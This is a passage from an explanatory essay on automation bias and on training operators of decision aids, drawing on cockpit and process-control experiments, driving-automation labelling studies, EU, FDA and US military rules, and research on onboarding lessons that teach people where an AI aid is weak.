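In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asking what the readings had been. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student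 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The three students' mistake closely resembles that of the airline pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared.

An instructor who judged trainees by whether they checked would have had no reason to correct those five students, because they opened every reading. It would be better to ask trainees to state what a reading is, and what it should be if the aid is right, before they accept the advice. None of these experiments tested that, but it follows fairly directly from where the errors arose. Students who had seen the aid fail may also have paid more attention to the readings they opened, since an increase in checking from 92.0% to 97.4% seems too small to account for a fall in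 errors from nine to two.

### Warnings and orders to check

The cockpit researchers had tried simpler methods in the 1990s. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly four simulated flights with the same monitoring aid as before, some alone and some in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students heard much the same warning about the aid as in the first experiment.

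One group was then told that they could check the aid's directives against the other instruments, and a second group was told that they must. A third group was also told that they must, and was taught what errors of omission and commission are, why people make them and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

The explanation was the only measure that made a significant difference, unlike the order to verify, the prompt on the screen or a second crew member. Students who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those who only had the order and 3.84 for those told that they could check. The explanation took a few minutes, and it left students making about a third fewer of these errors than the last group. But they still followed more than 40% of the wrong directives, and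 the explanation had no effect on how many unannounced events they missed, which averaged 1.85 of six whatever the instructions. In a companion study at NASA, two-person crews of pilots in a flight simulator made the same kinds of error.

The aid was wrong or silent twelve times in these students' four flights, which is more failures than anyone met in Berlin, yet this didn't work as failure exposure. The most likely reason is that many of the students never noticed the failures. If a student didn't respond to a gauge in the red, it went back to normal on its own after ten seconds, and pressing a button in response to a wrong directive had no obvious consequence. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, an untreated fault gets worse until the operator cannot ignore it, and a wrong repair order doesn't fix anything.

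A result from Skitka's first experiment fits this explanation. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer of its wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44). The causation could run either way, since someone who catches an error both avoids it and adds it to their count. In both cases, the important step is noticing the failure. If so, exposure to failures depends on someone, or something in the task, revealing the error, which doesn't happen in many real jobs.

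### The verdict that training cannot prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Whether that is a reason not to train operators depends on what "prevent" means and what kinds of training researchers had tried by then.

The earlier studies tried very different methods. Telling people to check had almost no effect on Skitka's students, while the Berlin students given the same instruction checked a great deal but still followed wrong diagnoses. Explaining the errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Exposing people to failures reduced errors, or at least increased checking, for the function that had failed. None of these methods eliminated the errors, so the verdict was right if "prevent" means "eliminate". The later experiments don't overturn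 it, since two of 44 students who had already received a wrong diagnosis still followed the next wrong one.

The verdict is wrong if it means that training makes no useful difference. Falls from 20.5% to 4.5% and from 80% to 18.2% are both useful. Manzey, who co-authored both the review and the Berlin experiments, doesn't seem to have read the verdict that way. In 2012 he and his colleagues cited the review in support of their recommendation to consider giving operators experience of failures during training.

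The amount of training also varied. Skitka's students had verbal instructions, a demonstration and a five-minute practice session. The students in Berlin spent at least four hours learning to run the system by hand before they used the aid, so they knew which readings to look at and what they meant. Telling people to verify a recommendation doesn't help much if they aren't good at it. None of the experiments compared failure exposure with and without this manual training, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit would remain in a short course that omitted it.

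### What small student experiments can show

The percentages in the 2008 experiment come from very small groups. Eight of ten students in one group overlooked the first fault the aid missed, as did two of eleven in the other. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the experiment is good evidence that experiencing misses during training helps people notice them. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97% for the first group and from about 2% to 52% for the second.

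Small samples are even less suited to showing that something has no effect. If experiencing misses had reduced how often people followed wrong diagnoses from, say, 85% to 60%, an experiment with 23 people would usually have failed to detect it. Two findings make it more credible that experiencing failures changes only how people use the function that failed. Wrong diagnoses and misses each had a detectable effect only on the use of their own function, and the experiment with a week's delay also supported the claim.

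The experiment with 88 students is larger, but the difference it found would not have been statistically significant by the researchers' test if one more student in the group with an early failure had followed the final diagnosis. Error rates also vary widely between experiments. Reichenbach and colleagues note that between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the research group's earlier AutoCAMS studies, which used much the same task. None of these figures is a reliable forecast for a hospital or a power station.

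Testing students instead of professional operators may matter less than one would think. Manzey and colleagues argue that engineering students are fairly similar to the people who run such systems. They worry more that the experiments lasted only hours, while complacency in real work develops over months or years. Evidence from tutoring suggests that wrong advice also misleads experts, though somewhat less often. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made teaching decisions with an AI's suggestions. When a wrong suggestion appeared as a simple label, the tutors gave a wrong answer 66.0% of the time and the online participants 75.5%.

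The failures in these experiments were also much more frequent than those of a good aid. The aid missed one in five training faults and failed on three of the 14 test faults. Trainees who see errors this often may think the real aid is worse than it is, so an instructor would also have to tell them the true rate. The failures followed no pattern that students could have recognised in advance, so students learned which function could fail but not under what conditions, and they had to check everything it produced.

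Researchers who work on AI aids have mostly tried other remedies for over-reliance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the main approaches into those that make users consider the evidence for themselves and those that help users understand the system's reliability through explanations or statements of certainty. Practising with an aid that fails belongs to neither group. The case for exposing trainees to failures therefore still relies heavily on simulated process control, and there is one particular reason to be careful about extending it to an AI that reads scans or suggests treatments.

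In AutoCAMS, operators can tell for certain from the readings whether a diagnosis is wrong, so extra suspicion adds a few clicks and rarely leads them to reject a correct one. A pathologist who doubts an AI's estimate can compare it only with their own. If seeing an aid fail during training made pathologists override more of an accurate aid's correct advice, the added errors could outnumber the ones the training helped them catch, as in the worked example. Experiments in which people can look up the right answer cannot show whether that would happen.

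## What developers tell operators: experiments and legal duties

Trainers can stage an aid's failures only if they know what those failures are, and for a new aid the developer has most of that knowledge. Operators also form expectations from the developer's material before training begins. Researchers have tested how much this material matters by describing the same system differently to different people and observing what they then believe and do.

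### One car under two names

The most detailed of these experiments concerns a car. Driving systems steer and brake by themselves while the driver supervises, so they are not decision aids, and drivers' behaviour in these studies is weak evidence of how often a doctor would follow a wrong diagnosis. But people probably form their idea of a machine's abilities from a description in a similar way with both kinds of system.

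Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, trained 90 people to use Super Cruise, a Cadillac system that controls speed and steering on certain highways. None of them had driven with such a system. Half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received material that stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and received material that stressed its capabilities and how much work it would save them. Both versions contained the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

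The two versions differed in emphasis and tone. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands on her lap near the wheel. Some participants in each group watched the video, some read a printed guide, and some rode with a researcher who demonstrated the system on a real road.

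After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system could cope in seven of 18 driving situations, including a tollbooth with a 10 mph limit, which it could not handle. That group also had more confidence in the system in all eight collision scenarios, such as a deer walking towards the lane, although Super Cruise is not a collision-avoidance system. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using it. Knowing the general rule did little to prevent the AutonoDrive group from forming false beliefs about particular situations.

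The participants then drove about 31 miles with the system. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel 88% of the time, compared with 77% for the DriveAssist group, and their feet off the pedals 70% of the time, compared with 54%. When the system returned control without notice at one point, 23% of the AutonoDrive drivers took more than five seconds to take the wheel, compared with 6% of the others, but the difference was not significant at the four-second cut-off that Singer and Jenness had chosen. Every group used the system for 92% or 93% of the drive, so stressing its limitations didn't put people off using it.

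Super Cruise cannot detect vehicles beside the car. After the drive, 84% of the DriveAssist group knew this, compared with 44% of the AutonoDrive group. Everyone in both groups had correctly answered after training that the system detects vehicles ahead, so the DriveAssist group had learned a specific limitation rather than simply becoming more pessimistic about the system. Their training material had given that limitation extra emphasis.

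Singer and Jenness changed the name, wording, pictures and tone together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of each. Recognizing that a name exaggerates what a system can do may not protect people much. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, yet the group still overestimated it.

### Demonstrations, and what experience corrects

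Participants who rode with the researcher rated their training as more useful for learning to turn the system on than video viewers rated theirs. But only 70% of them knew that the system would steer only on a limited-access highway, compared with 97% of those who had read the guide or watched the video. On the road, they kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, much more than the other two groups did, and they were the least likely to take back control within four seconds. Watching the system work seems to have made them comfortable with it without teaching them more about where it worked. On most questions about the system's abilities, though, the three groups gave similar answers.

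In this experiment, people grew more confident in a false impression after using the system themselves. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group wrongly believed that the system would slow down for a tight curve if the driver had set too high a speed. Afterwards, 62% believed it. They had driven for half an hour on a quiet highway in dry weather, where almost nothing happened that could have proved them wrong. Singer and Jenness suspect that they relied on their good overall impression of the system.

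Beggiato and Krems (2013) had found the opposite in a simulator, according to Singer and Jenness's summary. Their 51 participants read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. One was correct, one left out potential problems, and one added problems that didn't exist. Over three simulated drives in six weeks, the groups' beliefs became more accurate. The most likely reason for the difference is that the simulated drives gave people events to test their beliefs against.

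Participants who had read the idealised description began with high trust, lost it as they drove, and finished with the lowest trust of the three groups. Trust generally rose among those who had read the correct description or the one with invented problems. This gives developers a selfish reason to disclose limitations that customers will soon discover, but not rare failures, which they can usually leave out without losing customers' trust.

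People can also forget true information about a system. In a later study that Singer and Jenness describe, Beggiato and colleagues trained 15 people to use adaptive cruise control and had them drive the same route ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered. An operator who reads about a rare failure on the first day may therefore need to be reminded of it later, even if the system hasn't changed.

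### Telling people how accurate the aid is

A developer could avoid the problem of tone by publishing a reliability figure. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, tested what happens when that figure is wrong. People did two tasks at once with the help of automation that was right 75% of the time. The introduction to the automation described it as 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and another four.

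At first, people believed the reliability figure they had heard. After the first day, those who had heard 90% estimated the automation's reliability about right, but those who had heard 60% kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments. If an organisation exaggerates an aid's faults to keep its staff alert, they may therefore keep underestimating the aid even as they gain experience with it.

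The groups used the automation in nearly the same way, so here too, people's beliefs about an aid did not predict well how they used it. But knowing an aid's true accuracy can sometimes help. Walliser and colleagues (2016) had people work with four drones whose software identified targets as friendly or enemy. Those who knew how often the software was correct chose a more appropriate strategy and performed better.

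Explaining an aid's errors instead of quoting a figure can still lead people to rely on it too much. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students look at slides of terrain and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an aid that gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first but came to distrust it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

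That result suggests that openness about errors doesn't always make people careful. An explanation can make a mistake seem understandable, and therefore forgivable, without helping the operator recognise the next one. This is useful when the aid is good, because it stops people from abandoning the aid after one visible error, but harmful when the aid is poor. The explanation therefore has to come with an honest account of how often the error happens and in which cases.

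*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier remedies for AI errors into two types. Some attach a source, an explanation or a general disclaimer to the individual output. Others describe a category of task and how accurate the AI is on it. In an experiment of the second type, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave 225 participants short statements about how an AI performed on particular groups of cases. The participants judged reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. The descriptions improved accuracy in two ways that general warnings rarely achieve together. People noticed more of the AI's failures, and they relied on it more where it was more accurate.

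A developer can also have the aid display a confidence level with each answer. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment on managing uncrewed vehicles, this information did not help people use the automation more accurately or decide faster, nor did it increase their trust. Wiczorek and Manzey had earlier found that alarms graded by likelihood did help, but their participants were doing another task at the same time. People with little time to check may benefit more from a signal that shows them where to look.

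More information about the advice can also raise reliance without improving judgement. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, used-car buyers scored best when they saw both the separate assessments of each car and explanations of them. Their scores rose because they became more willing to follow an aid that was usually right, but they were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. If the aid had usually been wrong, this greater willingness would have lowered their scores.

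### What a usable instruction contains

These experiments favour statements that are specific and true, and that point to cases the operator can recognise. For a decision aid, a usable instruction should cover seven things:

- the task the aid is for, and who should use it
- the conditions in which the developer tested it
- its accuracy in each of those conditions
- the types of error it is known to make
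- signs that it may be making one
- how to check its advice
- when to stop using it

Consider the common warning "outputs may be inaccurate". For an imaginary aid that looks for lung nodules, with the error rates of the earlier worked example, the developer could replace it with this:

> This aid helps radiologists find lung nodules on chest scans of adults. Do not use it for children or to rule out any other disease. In our tests, it was right on 790 of 800 scans from the Model B scanner and 160 of 200 from the older Model A. Most of its errors on Model A scans were missed nodules near the edge of the image, usually where the edge looked grainy. If it reports no nodule on a Model A scan, switch off the aid's markings and examine the edges yourself before you accept the result. If you are still unsure, ask a second radiologist. If anyone replaces the scanner or updates the aid's software,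 stop using the aid until your hospital has tested it again.

It is much longer than the original, but a radiologist can act on nearly every sentence. Unlike "outputs may be inaccurate", it also gives them a reason to accept most of the aid's answers on Model B scans. The hospital would still have to add local facts, such as which rooms have a Model A scanner.

The instruction should include the numbers of scans because accuracy in conditions where the aid is weak is often estimated from a small sample. The aid got 160 of 200 Model A scans right, so its true accuracy on them is probably between about 74% and 85%. If it had got 16 of only 20 right, its measured accuracy would still be 80%, but the plausible range would be about 58% to 92%, and an instructor should be much less sure what to teach.

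Accuracy figures can also mislead when the disease is rarer in the hospital than in the test. Suppose an aid flags 90% of scans with a tumour and 5% of scans without one. If half of the developer's 1,000 test scans contained a tumour, the aid flagged 450 of those and 25 of the others, so about 95% of its alerts were right. In a screening clinic where ten patients in 1,000 have a tumour, the same rates mean it will flag nine of them along with about 50 healthy people, and only about 15% of its alerts will be right. A radiologist who has read "95% of alerts are correct" will be badly misled. The developer therefore needs to publish both rates and the mix of cases in the test, and the hospital needs to work out what share of alerts will be right for its own patients.

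Language-model aids are harder to describe this way, because they accept almost any text and their errors don't correspond neatly to a type of machine. Known errors can still become instructions. AI Consult flagged a normal blood-oxygen reading, so users could be told, "The tool may not allow for altitude; at this clinic a reading of 95% is normal." It also misread "FGC", so users could be told, "Write out abbreviations, and check any advice that seems to concern a different patient." Neither instruction covers undiscovered errors, and both need revision whenever the developer changes the underlying model.

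### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, makes much of this a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. It calls the developer the "provider" and the deploying organisation the "deployer". In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports.

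In the 2024 text, Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use, with information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy that the provider tested and deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance on specific groups of people. These requirements cover much of the list above. They are vaguer about signs of failure that an operator could spot in a single case, although the instructions must also describe the measures for human oversight.

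Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, so the drafters clearly had decision aids in mind. Awareness alone is a modest goal, though, since Skitka's students still made many such errors after someone had explained these errors to them.

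Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The instructions required by Article 13 go to the deployer, such as a hospital, so even excellent instructions might never reach the people who operate the system. For the two articles to result in trained operators, the hospital must turn the provider's information into training.

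None of these three articles yet binds high-risk systems. They were due to apply to many such systems from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed this. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Under the 2024 text, a tool for triaging emergency patients belongs to the first group, and an aid that is part of a medical device will usually belong to the second.

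Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who operate or use AI systems on their behalf, taking into account those people's knowledge and training and the context of use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement from the Commission and national governments. The final regulation amended the article, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* still lists it as an obligation.

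A general AI literacy course can teach a recruiter that AI systems reproduce patterns in their training data, but the recruiter needs a specific tool's instructions for use to learn, for example, that it undervalues applicants with career breaks. An employer in the EU already has a legal reason to provide the general training, but the AI Act does not require the tool's developer to supply the specific information until the high-risk rules apply.

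### Duties for medical aids in the United States

Under American law, the duties that apply to a clinical decision aid depend first on whether the software is a medical device. If it is, it must carry labelling. For devices that only licensed practitioners may use, federal rules require the labelling to cover how to use the device and any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions.

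Some software is exempt from these rules. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support functions from the definition of a device. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, issued new guidance on which functions qualify, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria. One excludes anything that analyses medical images, so an aid that reads pathology slides is still a device. A text-based tool that suggests diagnoses from a patient's notes may qualify.

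The fourth criterion matters most for training. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the developer must intend the software to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. In effect, the law allows lighter regulation of an aid because the doctor can check it. But the criterion concerns the software's purpose, not whether doctors catch its errors. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues could review the aid's sources and still often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

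Law firms' accounts of how the new guidance treats automation bias seem to conflict. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions as factors in whether software merely supports a professional. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA still warns about automation bias, particularly when time is short, and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. The most natural reading is that the FDA dropped these factors from one criterion but kept them under the criterion on independent review, so the two accounts can both be right. If so, a developer of an aid for emergencies still couldn't avoid regulation just by showing the doctor the aid's reasons.

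If a tool is excluded from the definition of a device, the federal rules on device labelling don't apply to it. A hospital may then have to obtain the tool's error rates and known weaknesses through its contract with the developer, and the best time to ask for them is before signing.

### Duties for weapon operators

The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Some semi-autonomous weapons have software that points out or ranks possible targets, and this software most resembles a decision aid.

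For both groups, the military departments must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and in the doctrine and procedures for using it. They must also establish training, and review it periodically, to make sure operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy. The directive requires this understanding to hold under realistic operational conditions, including when an adversary is trying to interfere. This is more demanding than general literacy because an enemy may deliberately create the cases in which the aid fails.

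The directive gives no method for testing whether operators have this understanding. Its strictest check applies only to autonomous weapons that need senior approval. Before the military fields one, three senior officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. Semi-autonomous weapons don't go through that review, so the department that fields them is largely responsible for judging its own training.

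These duties may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. CSIS argues that the chain of software from finding a target to striking it should itself count as a weapon system, which would need a new definition. If the Pentagon adopted one, the training duties could cover more of the software that recommends targets.

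### Will anyone read the instructions?

One objection is that these duties will produce documents nobody reads, and experience with cars partly supports it. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* notes that manuals don't give drivers intuitive access to the information they need. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, participants found videos more entertaining and easier to follow than the owner's manual, and several would have turned to the manual only afterwards, for more depth. Participants understood what the driving systems were for but were less sure of specifics such as warnings and appropriate use, which drivers most need to know to drive safely.

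Legal duties could make this worse. A developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to list every conceivable risk, and the three warnings that matter are hard to find in a list of 60. A developer that never tested its aid on old scanners or on children can also comply with a duty to disclose known weaknesses while knowing very little. Enthusiastic marketing may outweigh even good instructions, as it outweighed the limitations given in the AutonoDrive video.

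The document's most important readers are the people who design the training, so operators don't have to read it themselves. The designers must decide which failures to stage and which cases deserve a second look, and the developer may be the only party that has run the aid on thousands of cases with known answers. If the developer doesn't share what it found, the hospital must either repeat the testing or let its doctors discover the aid's weaknesses while treating patients.

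Singer and Jenness's experiment partly supports this reply, because people did learn specific limitations when the material stressed them. But the researchers made sure that every participant went through the material, and no employer can assume that its staff will. A hospital that receives the seven items above could put the two or three most useful on the aid's screen and in the first training session, and keep the rest for the staff who teach and audit. It would then have to test whether doctors can apply what they've been told, since a signature confirming that someone has read the instructions doesn't prove that they did.

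## Teaching where an aid is weak through chosen examples

A radiologist who has read that an aid misses nodules near grainy edges still has to recognise a grainy edge. Onboarding, a short lesson people take before they first use an aid, can teach this with examples. Learners work through selected cases and see the aid's answer and the right one. Researchers have developed ways to choose the cases and have tested whether people decide better after the lesson.

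### What pathologists wanted to know

For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai, Samantha Winter and colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted reasons for individual predictions, but before using the system they also wanted to know its strengths and limitations, what its designers had optimised it for, and whether it tended to give severe or lenient grades. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

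*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team then tried to write such a lesson and found that much of the information didn't exist. Pathologists asked about difficult kinds of sample, such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the test samples that way, so the team couldn't calculate the aid's accuracy on them without new labels. Knowledge of the aid's odder errors, such as marking half of a single gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, was scattered among the engineers. Pathologists also couldn't decide when to rely on the aid from accuracy figures alone, because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case.

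The team addressed this with a rule that started from the pathologist's own impression. The aid was particularly good at telling the mildest grade of cancer from the next one up, so the team advised pathologists who were unsure between the two to consider the aid's answer carefully if it gave the milder grade. Otherwise, they might grade the cancer too high. Twenty pathologists used the aid in a study, with a short weekly reminder of the lesson, and in their feedback they named this rule as the most useful part. They graded more accurately with the aid than without it, but all of them had taken the lesson, so the study can't show how much the lesson contributed.

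### Choosing examples that teach when to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, chose the examples by calculation. In their model, a person either answers a case alone or defers, which means letting the aid answer. The aim is to minimise the average loss:

L = average of [ r · ℓ(a, y) + (1 − r) · ℓ(h, y) ]

Here y is the right answer, a is the aid's answer, h is the person's answer, ℓ is the loss from an error, and r is 1 if the person defers to the aid and 0 if they don't. The loss in each case therefore comes from the aid's error if the person defers, and from their own error otherwise. The researchers assume that the lesson changes only r, the choice of when to defer.

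They also assume that people apply what they learned from an example to similar cases, and otherwise do what they would have done anyway. A program tries every candidate example with every possible size for the group of similar cases around it, keeps the combination that would reduce L most, and then repeats the search for the next example. If deferring is better either for all the cases in a group or for none of them, this search achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reduction possible with the best lesson of the same length. That guarantee holds only for learners who behave as the model assumes.

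The program also needs information about which cases people get wrong on their own. In one set of simulations, learners without a lesson scored 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. Thirty examples cut this gap to 6.4 points when the program had full information about the learner, but only to 13.5 points when it had no information about where the learner tended to make mistakes.

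For each example, the lesson has four steps:

1. The learner answers the question or lets the aid answer it.
2. They see the right answer, the aid's answer and whether they should have deferred.
3. They see two contrasting cases that mark the edge of the group, one where deferring is better and one where it isn't, and the words most typical of the group.
4. They write a rule for when to rely on the aid in cases like these.

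The researchers tested this on crowdworkers answering questions about Wikipedia passages. They had found that a real question-answering system's errors formed only a few small groups, so they built an artificial aid that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest. Fifty people took a lesson of nine examples, then had to decide whether to use the aid's answer without seeing it first. Another 50 took no lesson but could see the answer before deciding.

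The two groups did about equally well, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 on a 100-point measure of how closely their answers matched the right ones. The comparison put the lesson at a disadvantage, because the untaught group had extra information. But only 25 of the 50 learners wrote accurate rules about which topics the aid was good or bad at, even though its errors followed a clearer pattern than those of most real aids. Those 25 scored 62.8 and the other learners 53.5, although the higher scorers may have been more careful workers to begin with.

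### Describing weak regions in words

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write the rules instead. Their method looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases where people's usual way of relying on the aid causes avoidable mistakes. For a region N, the gain from teaching a new rule is

G(N) = sum over the cases in N of [ ℓ(y, H₀) − ℓ(y, H₁) ]

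H₀ is the decision a person would make by habit, and H₁ is the decision they would make by following the rule, which is either "use the aid's answer" or "ignore it". If every mistake counts as 1, G(N) is the number of mistakes the rule would prevent. To estimate people's habits, the researchers had 25 participants do the task with and without the aid. The program can also set a minimum and maximum size for a region and require that the same choice be best for most of its cases.

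A language model then writes a first description of each region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The program looks for counterexamples, which are outside cases that fit the description well and inside cases that fit it badly, and the model revises the description. One region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description didn't mention that the highways were empty, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program found a picture of a busy city street at night, the model added that the highway was uncongested.

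In the lesson, participants try a case from each region, find out whether they and the aid were right, and then see the region's description, the recommended choice, and how accurate the aid and people are there. At the end they repeat the cases they got wrong. The researchers tested the lesson on spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs and on answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

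| Percentage of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the aid, no lesson | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the aid, after the lesson | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| No lesson, but recommendations on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Lesson and recommendations on screen | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The lesson improved accuracy on the traffic lights but not on the exam questions. People and the aid were about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so knowing whose answer to use for which pictures could help a lot. On the exam questions, the aid was much better than the participants, so they had less to gain from overriding it. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which often stated that the question lacked necessary information. Participants could learn from these explanations when to doubt the aid, without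 any lesson.

The effect of the descriptions is less clear. Another group practised on examples with feedback but no descriptions, and the program chose their examples by a different method. They scored 80.4% on the traffic lights, and the difference between that and 82.6% could be due to chance.

Everyone in the traffic-light experiment also saw a card listing the aid's accuracy on different kinds of picture, such as 90% for pictures with more than five traffic lights and 62% for those with one to four. These figures are hard to use because a person who can't tell whether a blurred picture contains any traffic lights can't count them either.

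### Tutorials, literacy lessons and missing information

A lesson can also teach people the patterns a model has found. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model got 86% right, partly by using cues few people would notice. For example, the word "Chicago" suggests a fake, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

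Participants learned such cues from written guidelines, from ten examples or from both. Afterwards they scored about 60% without the model's help, only slightly better than people with no tutorial, and carefully chosen examples worked no better than random ones. When the model highlighted telltale words during the task and showed which answer each one suggested, people scored above 70%. About 74% of those who took a tutorial called it useful, so trainees' approval is a poor guide to how much they have learned.

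Literacy lessons explain how machine learning works in general. In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin ran a randomised experiment in which laypeople took short tutorials and then made decisions with a model's help, some on cases like its training data and some on unfamiliar ones. Some forms of the tutorial helped some participants rely on the model more appropriately. A general lesson can prepare people for unfamiliar cases, which a list of a model's known weaknesses doesn't cover. Doctors have since taken much longer courses of this kind in randomised trials.

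For some decisions, an instructor has no clear right answer to show. A risk score for child maltreatment, for example, may predict something different from what a social worker has to decide. In *Training Towards Critical Use* (2023), Anna Kawakami and colleagues had novices practise screening reports of maltreatment using an AI's predictions and a written account of each case that the model had no access to. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns resembling those of experienced workers, drawing on the written accounts. This doesn't prove that their decisions were better, since experienced workers can be wrong too. But such practice is a way to teach operators what information an aid lacks, even when nobody can count its errors.

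### Teaching people a language model's errors

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lesson on exam questions had failed. They first checked whether language models have weak regions worth teaching, using two measures for any group of questions:

- coverage: the errors in the group divided by all of the model's errors
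- error ratio: the errors in the group divided by the correct answers in the group

The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if the model was wrong at least one time in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by topic, GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. (The researchers left out one further topic, which had no correct answers.) Someone who learned GPT-4o's one weak topic would still not know where nearly 90% of its errors fell. If this holds for newer models, better models will make fewer errors, but a lesson will cover a smaller share of them.

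Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could find the weak topics without being told what they were. A grader scored how well each generated description matched the true topic, from 1 to 5. The method from the traffic-light experiment never averaged more than 3.25, and a score of 3 often meant that the description left out something essential. Simply giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most tests, scoring as high as 4.47, but it scored only 2.17 in one.

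Finally, they repeated the lesson on exam questions with 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Before and after the lesson, participants recorded whether they would use the AI for each question, without answering the questions themselves. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the AI's failures. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice, and there was no untaught group for comparison.

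This result is compatible with the earlier failure, because a person may learn that the AI is bad at a subject without being able to answer the question any better themselves. An operator can use that knowledge only if they have another option, such as asking a colleague or ordering a test.

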